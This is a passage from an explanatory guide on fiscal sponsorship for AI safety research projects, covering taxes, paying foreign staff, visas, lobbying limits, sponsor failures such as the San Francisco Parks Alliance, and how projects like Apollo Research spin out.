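The IRS may also question the claim. George Washington University offers some of its postdoctoral fellows a template letter in case the IRS asks why they paid no self-employment tax. A grant may be taxable even if the funder sends no tax form. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropologists, sends its US grantees no form and warns them of this.

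EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* says that many countries treat a grant as self-employment income if it is the grantee's main income, and that grantees can include the cost of tax advice in their application. It is safer to assume self-employment when budgeting, and an adviser can then say whether the grant qualifies as a fellowship.

### Staff in other countries

A US sponsor can pay someone abroad in three ways. The simplest is a contractor agreement, under which the researcher invoices the sponsor and handles tax and insurance at home. If the sponsor has its own entity in the researcher's country, it can employ them through that entity. Otherwise it can pay an employer of record, a company that legally employs the researcher for the sponsor and runs a local payroll. Rethink Priorities hires through its US and UK entities and uses an employer of record elsewhere.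 The project normally pays the employer of record's fees and local employer taxes, which can be much higher than the 7.65% employer payroll tax in the US.

Ashgro works with projects in most countries. In a testimonial on Ashgro's page *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of AISafety Info credits it with helping to work out how to pay a global team. Researchers should still ask how Ashgro or any other sponsor would pay them in their country, because the method determines their pension, sick leave and protection from dismissal.

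Contractor agreements are cheap, but they risk misclassification. Courts and tax authorities look at how a person works as well as what the contract calls them. Someone who works full time for one project for two years, takes instructions from its lead and uses its equipment looks like an employee in many countries. If an authority agrees, the sponsor may owe back taxes, unpaid benefits and fines, and may try to recover the money from the project's fund. The risk is much lower for a specialist who spends three weeks on a security review and has other clients.

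A contractor's agreement also needs a clause on intellectual property. In the US, an employer usually owns the copyright in what employees write for their jobs, but a contractor generally keeps the copyright in their own work unless a written agreement transfers it.

### Visas

A US work visa generally requires a job with a US employer, so a Model A sponsor can support one, but a Model C sponsor, which only makes grants, usually cannot. The sponsor must also be willing to take on the legal duties and lawyers' fees. The main visa options depend on the circumstances of both the sponsor and the researcher.

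| Visa | What the sponsor needs | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| US H-1B | A job that normally requires a specific degree, at the local market wage | The degree or its equivalent, and a lottery place unless the sponsor is exempt |
| US O-1 | Willingness to petition as employer or agent | A record of extraordinary ability, such as awards and influential papers |
| US TN | A job in a profession on the treaty list | Canadian or Mexican citizenship and the right qualifications |
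| UK Skilled Worker | A UK licence to sponsor workers | An eligible job that pays above the salary threshold |
| UK Global Talent | Nothing | Usually an endorsement from an approved UK body |

A sponsor can apply for an H-1B at any time of year if it is exempt from the annual cap of 85,000 places, as universities and nonprofit research organisations are. Other sponsors must enter a lottery in the spring for a job that starts in October. To qualify as a nonprofit research organisation, a charity must have research as a fundamental activity. Rethink Priorities does research itself, but a sponsor that mainly does administration would have to argue that its projects' research is its own. This is legally true under Model A, but a researcher should ask whether the immigration authorities have already accepted this argument from that sponsor.

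The exemption could also save a great deal of money. In June 2026 a federal judge struck down a $100,000 charge on new H-1B visas that President Trump had ordered in September 2025. The administration then proposed a fee of $103,265 through the normal rulemaking process. According to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), the proposed fee covers only petitions under the cap, so exempt research organisations would not pay it. Trump has also extended the original order for a year while the government appeals. Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (2026) reports that the order generally spared people already in the US on student visas and renewals of existing H-1Bs. A sponsor hiring from abroad should check the status of both measures before filing.

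Rethink Priorities reports 32 successful visa applications in the UK and US by the end of 2025. It doesn't report the types of visa or how many applications failed, so the figure shows that it has experience but not how often it succeeds. Many sponsors have no such record. A researcher who cannot get a visa may still be able to do the work from their home country through an employer of record.

### Lobbying and elections

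A 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, and the ban covers the projects it sponsors. Under Model A, a breach by one project puts the sponsor's tax exemption at risk, and with it the funding of all its other projects. Ashgro, for example, says it could not support a campaign to elect a member of Congress who intends to push for AI safety measures.

A charity can legally lobby, meaning try to influence legislation, within limits. By default, lobbying must not be a substantial part of its activities, which is a vague standard. The charity can choose a numerical limit instead: 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A sponsor with $5 million in annual charitable spending could therefore spend $400,000 on lobbying, with no more than a quarter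 of that spent on urging the public to contact legislators. All its Model A projects share that allowance, so the template requires each project to get its lobbying plans approved in advance. A funder may also forbid the use of its grant for lobbying.

An AI policy team can publish a balanced study of how different countries require developers to test their models, or answer a regulator's consultation on technical standards, without lobbying. If it emails senators to ask them to vote for a particular AI safety bill, the staff time counts as lobbying and the sponsor has to track it. Ashgro also treats a paper supporting proposed AI safety legislation as limited activity. A team that expects to spend most of its time on such work may need a different kind of organisation, such as a 501(c)(4), a US nonprofit that can lobby without these limits but cannot offer its donors a tax deduction.

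## What goes wrong, and how projects change sponsor or leave

Under Model A, a sponsor and all its projects are a single legal entity. The sponsor would normally charge the cost of a lawsuit to the project concerned, but anything beyond that project's fund would have to come out of the sponsor's general money. If that money runs out, the sponsor can't pay anyone's staff. Bad publicity about one project also affects the others, because outsiders see one organisation.

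Sponsors respond with common rules on what projects may spend, where staff may travel, whom they hire and what they say in public. Rethink Priorities (2023), for example, told applicants that it expected projects to follow its employment practices, particularly its policies on harassment and conflicts of interest. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also answered to Rethink Priorities' board while Rethink Priorities sponsored it, according to IAPS's *Governance*. A well-run independent organisation would have most of these rules anyway, but limits on public statements are a bigger sacrifice, especially for researchers whose work includes criticising AI companies.

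### The argument against large umbrellas

The LessWrong post *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing* argued against this arrangement in 2023. Because one project's mistake can hurt the others, it said, the easiest policy for a sponsor is to make every project more cautious, which rules out some risks that a small organisation would sensibly take on its own. Even when nobody objects to a risk, the project still has to ask, and people then either negotiate over something none of them cares much about or give up. The post recommended investigating these drawbacks deliberately, since they are harder to see than the savings from sponsorship.

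Most of the post's examples come from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities. By November 2022 they sponsored about a dozen projects, including the careers service 80,000 Hours and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), as well as three independent researchers. That month FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose foundation was one of their donors, collapsed. All three examples are second-hand to some degree:

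- A leader at one of the projects wanted to comment publicly on a controversial issue, and someone at Effective Ventures said no. The author heard this from an anonymous source, who then added so many qualifications that it was no longer clear whether the refusal was a mistake, or even final.
- Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure reported that Effective Ventures had told the philosopher Will MacAskill, then one of its trustees, not to publish his reflections on FTX. This turned out to be broadly right. MacAskill tried several times to publish, and the charities' lawyers strongly advised them not to allow it.
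- Luke Freeman, who ran the project Giving What We Can, said that the board had stopped its annual pledge drive under a cautious general rule and had no time to consider exceptions. Freeman was directly involved, so this is the best-sourced of the three. The author thought the decision itself was reasonable.

This is weak evidence for a general claim, and the author admits that there are few public examples. The author treats the difficulty of telling the first story as a sign of the problem, which makes the argument hard to test because a lack of examples would also support it.

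An independent charity that had taken FTX's money would probably have received the same legal advice, but sponsorship meant that the advice affected more people. In late 2022, staff at every Effective Ventures project needed central approval for any public statement about FTX, regardless of their own project's dealings with it. The charities relaxed the rule in February 2023, but some staff remained unsure what they could say.

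The projects also shared financial risk. In 2022 some spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid, in effect using up general funds that nobody had assigned to them. The two charities later paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation that year. The money came from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use, so the other projects' donors did not pay for the settlement.

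These problems grow with the number and size of the projects, so sponsorship is acceptable, according to the post, for short projects and for launching new ones. A long stay with one sponsor can also work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received grants for AI Impacts, a small research group, in both 2023 and 2026, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table.

### What happened to Effective Ventures' projects

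In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures UK decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations, which most of the projects also wanted. Giving What We Can left on 31 August 2024. The charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) lists the later departures: GovAI on 15 November 2024, the research group Forethought on 28 February 2025, 80,000 Hours on 31 March 2025, and Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for teenagers, on 11 April 2025.

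These exits took nine to 17 months from the decision, with a cooperative sponsor and well-funded projects. The Centre for Effective Altruism took longer and was still part of Effective Ventures at the end of 2025. SFF's 2026 table lists Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc. as the grant recipient, so the centre appears to have its own American entity now.

Effective Ventures also closed Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford that critics had called extravagant. It bought the property in 2022 and sold it in November 2025 for £6 million, after writing down its value by £8.6 million. The British charity will not sponsor new projects and expects to wind down.

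### When a sponsor closes its programme

A sponsor can also stop offering the service. Rethink Charity, a separate organisation from Rethink Priorities, decided to end its sponsorship programme in 2022 because it thought others could now do the job as well or better at a similar cost. It helped its projects with their next steps and named Effective Ventures' operations team, Rethink Priorities and Players Philanthropy Fund as alternatives. A project that chose Effective Ventures would have had to move again after the November 2023 decision.

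AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, had offered researchers sponsorship, free health coaching, a newsletter, an online discussion group and a widely used list of resources. Its head, JJ Hepburn, paused the main programme indefinitely after it ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. Hepburn was also burnt out and no longer wanted to run it, even with full funding. The fund had delayed because it was short of money itself, but had not told Hepburn this. Another donor could have paid for a year but was waiting for the fund to decide.

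The charity continued to sponsor other projects, and Hepburn expected the pause not to affect that sponsorship. But one researcher lost a possible route to a UK visa, which AI Safety Support had discussed becoming able to sponsor.

Hepburn had already started Ashgro by then, so the pause came in 2022 or later. Ashgro's tax returns, republished on the website Siviq, give 2022 as its year of formation and list Jason Hepburn as its president. An older mission statement in the returns, about helping new and aspiring AI safety researchers, closely matches AI Safety Support's work. The two organisations share a founder and a purpose, but Ashgro declared no related organisation in its 2024 return, and nothing in the returns indicates that either owns or controls the other.

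### When a sponsor spends its projects' money

The San Francisco Parks Alliance was more than 50 years old and sponsored about 80 community groups that looked after parks and open spaces. In 2025 its leaders admitted that they had spent at least $3.8 million of restricted money on the charity's own operating costs, according to KQED, a public broadcaster. The Alliance closed that June. The director of Sutro Stewards, one of the sponsored groups, said it had close to $200,000 in reserves with the Alliance (Pena, 2025, *SF nonprofit subpoenaed after community groups report millions in donation money missing*).

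The groups' money was legally restricted, but a sponsor can still breach a restriction and pay its own rent with a project's cash. Once the cash is gone, the project can complain to a regulator or make a claim, but the sponsor may have nothing left to pay with.

There had been signs of trouble for months. 48 Hills, a local news site, found that complaints about the Alliance's payments had reached the city's parks department as early as autumn 2024. The Alliance told a major donor, Nicola Miner of the Baker Street Foundation, that it was struggling to pay its bills, according to The Potrero View. Miner told KQED that the Alliance had asked her foundation for general operating money without revealing that it had misused the foundation's earlier grant.

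On 22 April 2025 the head of the parks department told the Alliance's board that he believed it had broken its grant agreements. Mission Local (2025) quotes the minutes, which record "restricted funds not held in restricted accounts".

The former chief executive and treasurer told a city hearing in July that they had known nothing about the misuse, according to 48 Hills' *Parks Alliance leaders accept no responsibility for the group's scandal and collapse* (2025). If that is true, even an honest assurance from a sponsor's senior staff may be unreliable, so a project should ask for figures.

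### Checking a sponsor's finances

An online balance is useful for budgeting, but it shows only what the sponsor owes the project, and the sponsor may not have the cash. A project can check by comparing the sponsor's total cash with the total that donors have restricted, both of which are in the sponsor's annual return, Form 990.

Ashgro's 2024 return lists $3.19 million in cash and savings at the end of the year and $2.91 million in restricted net assets. Ashgro could have paid out every restricted dollar and had about $284,000 left, compared with $77,200 in unpaid bills and accrued expenses. It also reported that it had an independent audit and, in answer to a question on the form, that it knew of no significant diversion of its assets.

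The previous year's accounts show why the audit matters. In its 2023 return, Ashgro had classed all $1.64 million of its net assets as unrestricted. The auditors moved $1.52 million to the restricted category, leaving about $118,000 unrestricted. Ashgro explained the change in its next return and called it immaterial because total net assets were the same. Nothing suggests that Ashgro misspent any money, but someone who read only the 2023 return would have thought it had almost 14 times as much unrestricted money as it did.

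A sponsor can also run short of money it can spend freely despite having large total funds. In June 2024 Effective Ventures UK had £43.3 million in net funds, but its free reserves, the part it could spend on anything, were negative £1.3 million. A year later they had recovered to about £63,000.

Tax returns come out long after the events they describe, so a project with much at stake should also ask its sponsor for:

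- the latest audited accounts, and any letter in which the auditors list weaknesses in its financial controls
- a recent cash total alongside the total of restricted funds, at least every quarter
- the sponsor's policy on borrowing from restricted funds, and whether it has ever done so
- the share of its fee income that comes from its largest projects.

The first sign of trouble a project notices will probably be late salaries or reimbursements. One late payment may only mean someone was on holiday. Several in a row, or a sponsor's refusal to give a cash figure, would be a good reason to talk to the funder and look for another sponsor.

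A project can also leave less money with the sponsor. If a funder pays a two-year grant in four instalments, a sponsor's failure in the first six months puts only a quarter of the grant at risk. But the funder also has more chances to change its mind. Keeping copies of grant agreements, contracts, accounts and code takes almost no effort and would make a sudden move much easier.

### Which projects have moved

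Changes in the receiving charity between SFF's rounds roughly show which projects have left a sponsor. The table below covers some of the clearer cases. The years are those of the grants, and the projects may have moved at any time between them.

| Project | Earlier receiving charity | Later receiving charity |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Ashgro (2024) | Its own entity (2025) |
| AI Futures Project | Epistea (2024) | Its own entity (2025) |
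| Tarbell, which trains AI journalists | Players Philanthropy Fund (2024) | Its own entity (2025) |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Lightcone Infrastructure (2024) | Its own entity (2025) |
| Apollo Research | Rethink Priorities (2024) | Its own company (2026) |
| Epoch AI | Rethink Priorities (2024) | Its own entity (2026) |
| IAPS | Rethink Priorities (2025) | Its own entity (2026) |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | Impact Academy (2025) | Its own entity (2026) |
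| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | Ashgro (2025) | Principles of Intelligence (2026) |
| Eisenstat Research Program | Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ashgro (2025) | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2026) |

Most of these projects left to become independent. AFFINE is the only one that moved entirely from one sponsor to another. Its new sponsor, a research organisation, received no grants on behalf of other projects in the 2025 round, but in 2026 it received them for AFFINE and two others. The Singapore AI Safety Hub went from sponsored project to sponsor within a year, and now receives a grant for Neo Research.

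SFF's table gives no reasons for these moves. It also leaves out projects that closed or failed to win a second grant, so it makes leaving a sponsor look more successful than it probably is.

Departures can weaken a sponsor, because the projects most able to leave often pay the largest fees. Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, spent about $500,000 through Ashgro in 2024, or 22% of Ashgro's programme spending, and had left by the 2025 round.

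### How a spin-out works

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, launched in 2023 as a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It expected demand for its research and testing to grow, and thought this demand would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It also wanted to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, and had raised money from investors to build them. Epoch AI left the same sponsor to become a charity, and Epoch AI's *Our Funding* describes it as an independent 501(c)(3).

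The first step is to set up the new entity, with a board, a bank account and insurance. Schulman Consulting's *Fiscal Sponsorship Insights* warns that departing projects often overlook governance, probably because the sponsor's board has handled it. 80,000 Hours (2025) set up two British entities with separate boards, a nonprofit company for its services and operations and a registered charity to handle donations. Apollo reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. A project that is only changing sponsor can skip most of this, but the new sponsor still has to accept the project.

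The project should give notice only once it knows when the new entity can receive money. If the IRS has not yet granted the new entity charitable status, the sponsor may be unable to transfer the balance, and the project may have to stay longer or find a temporary sponsor.

The sponsor's board then has to approve the transfer, and each funder has to confirm that the new entity may take over its grant, including any instalments still to come. It helps to raise this early. Apollo had been telling its funders since 2023 that it might become a company. When Luthien, an AI safety nonprofit without a sponsor, made a similar change in 2026, it contacted everyone who had supported it about the existing grant money.

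Next, the sponsor closes the project's accounts, keeps enough for outstanding bills and sends the rest to the new entity. This is fairly simple if the new entity is a charity with the same purpose. A project that becomes a company can't simply take the donations with it. When Apollo Research announced its move, it had not settled the future of its nonprofit entity, but planned to spend the remaining funds on that entity's mission, for example by helping to build the field of AI evaluations. SFF's 2026 grant to the new company is for "AI scheming and governance work", whereas its 2024 grant through Rethink Priorities was for general support of Apollo. The narrower wording probably prevents the donation from funding the company's commercial products.

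Code, data and trademarks need a written transfer, because under Model A they usually belong to the sponsor. A charity can give them to another charity, but giving valuable property to a company would enrich the company's owners. Apollo therefore paid an outside firm to value the intellectual property and bought it from the nonprofit at that price. A small team that wants to start a company may have to buy the code it wrote, so it helps to find out early what that code might be worth.

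The sponsor also signed the project's contracts, so the new entity has to ask each landlord, cloud provider and data supplier to transfer the agreement or sign a new one. If the new entity is a company, it will lose some charity discounts.

Staff need new employment contracts that start the day after the old ones end, with payroll and health insurance already running. The sponsor and the new entity should agree in writing who pays for unused holiday. In the UK, employees often transfer automatically on their existing terms, and the employers must consult them first.

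Visas can take longer than everything else. A new American employer has to file its own petition for anyone on an H-1B, O-1 or TN visa, and a British one needs its own licence to employ someone on a Skilled Worker visa. The worst case is a researcher who got an H-1B without the lottery because the sponsor was exempt from the cap. If the new employer isn't exempt, that researcher may have to enter the lottery and might not be selected. The project should get an immigration lawyer's advice before it sets a leaving date, and may need to ask the sponsor to keep employing the visa holder for longer.
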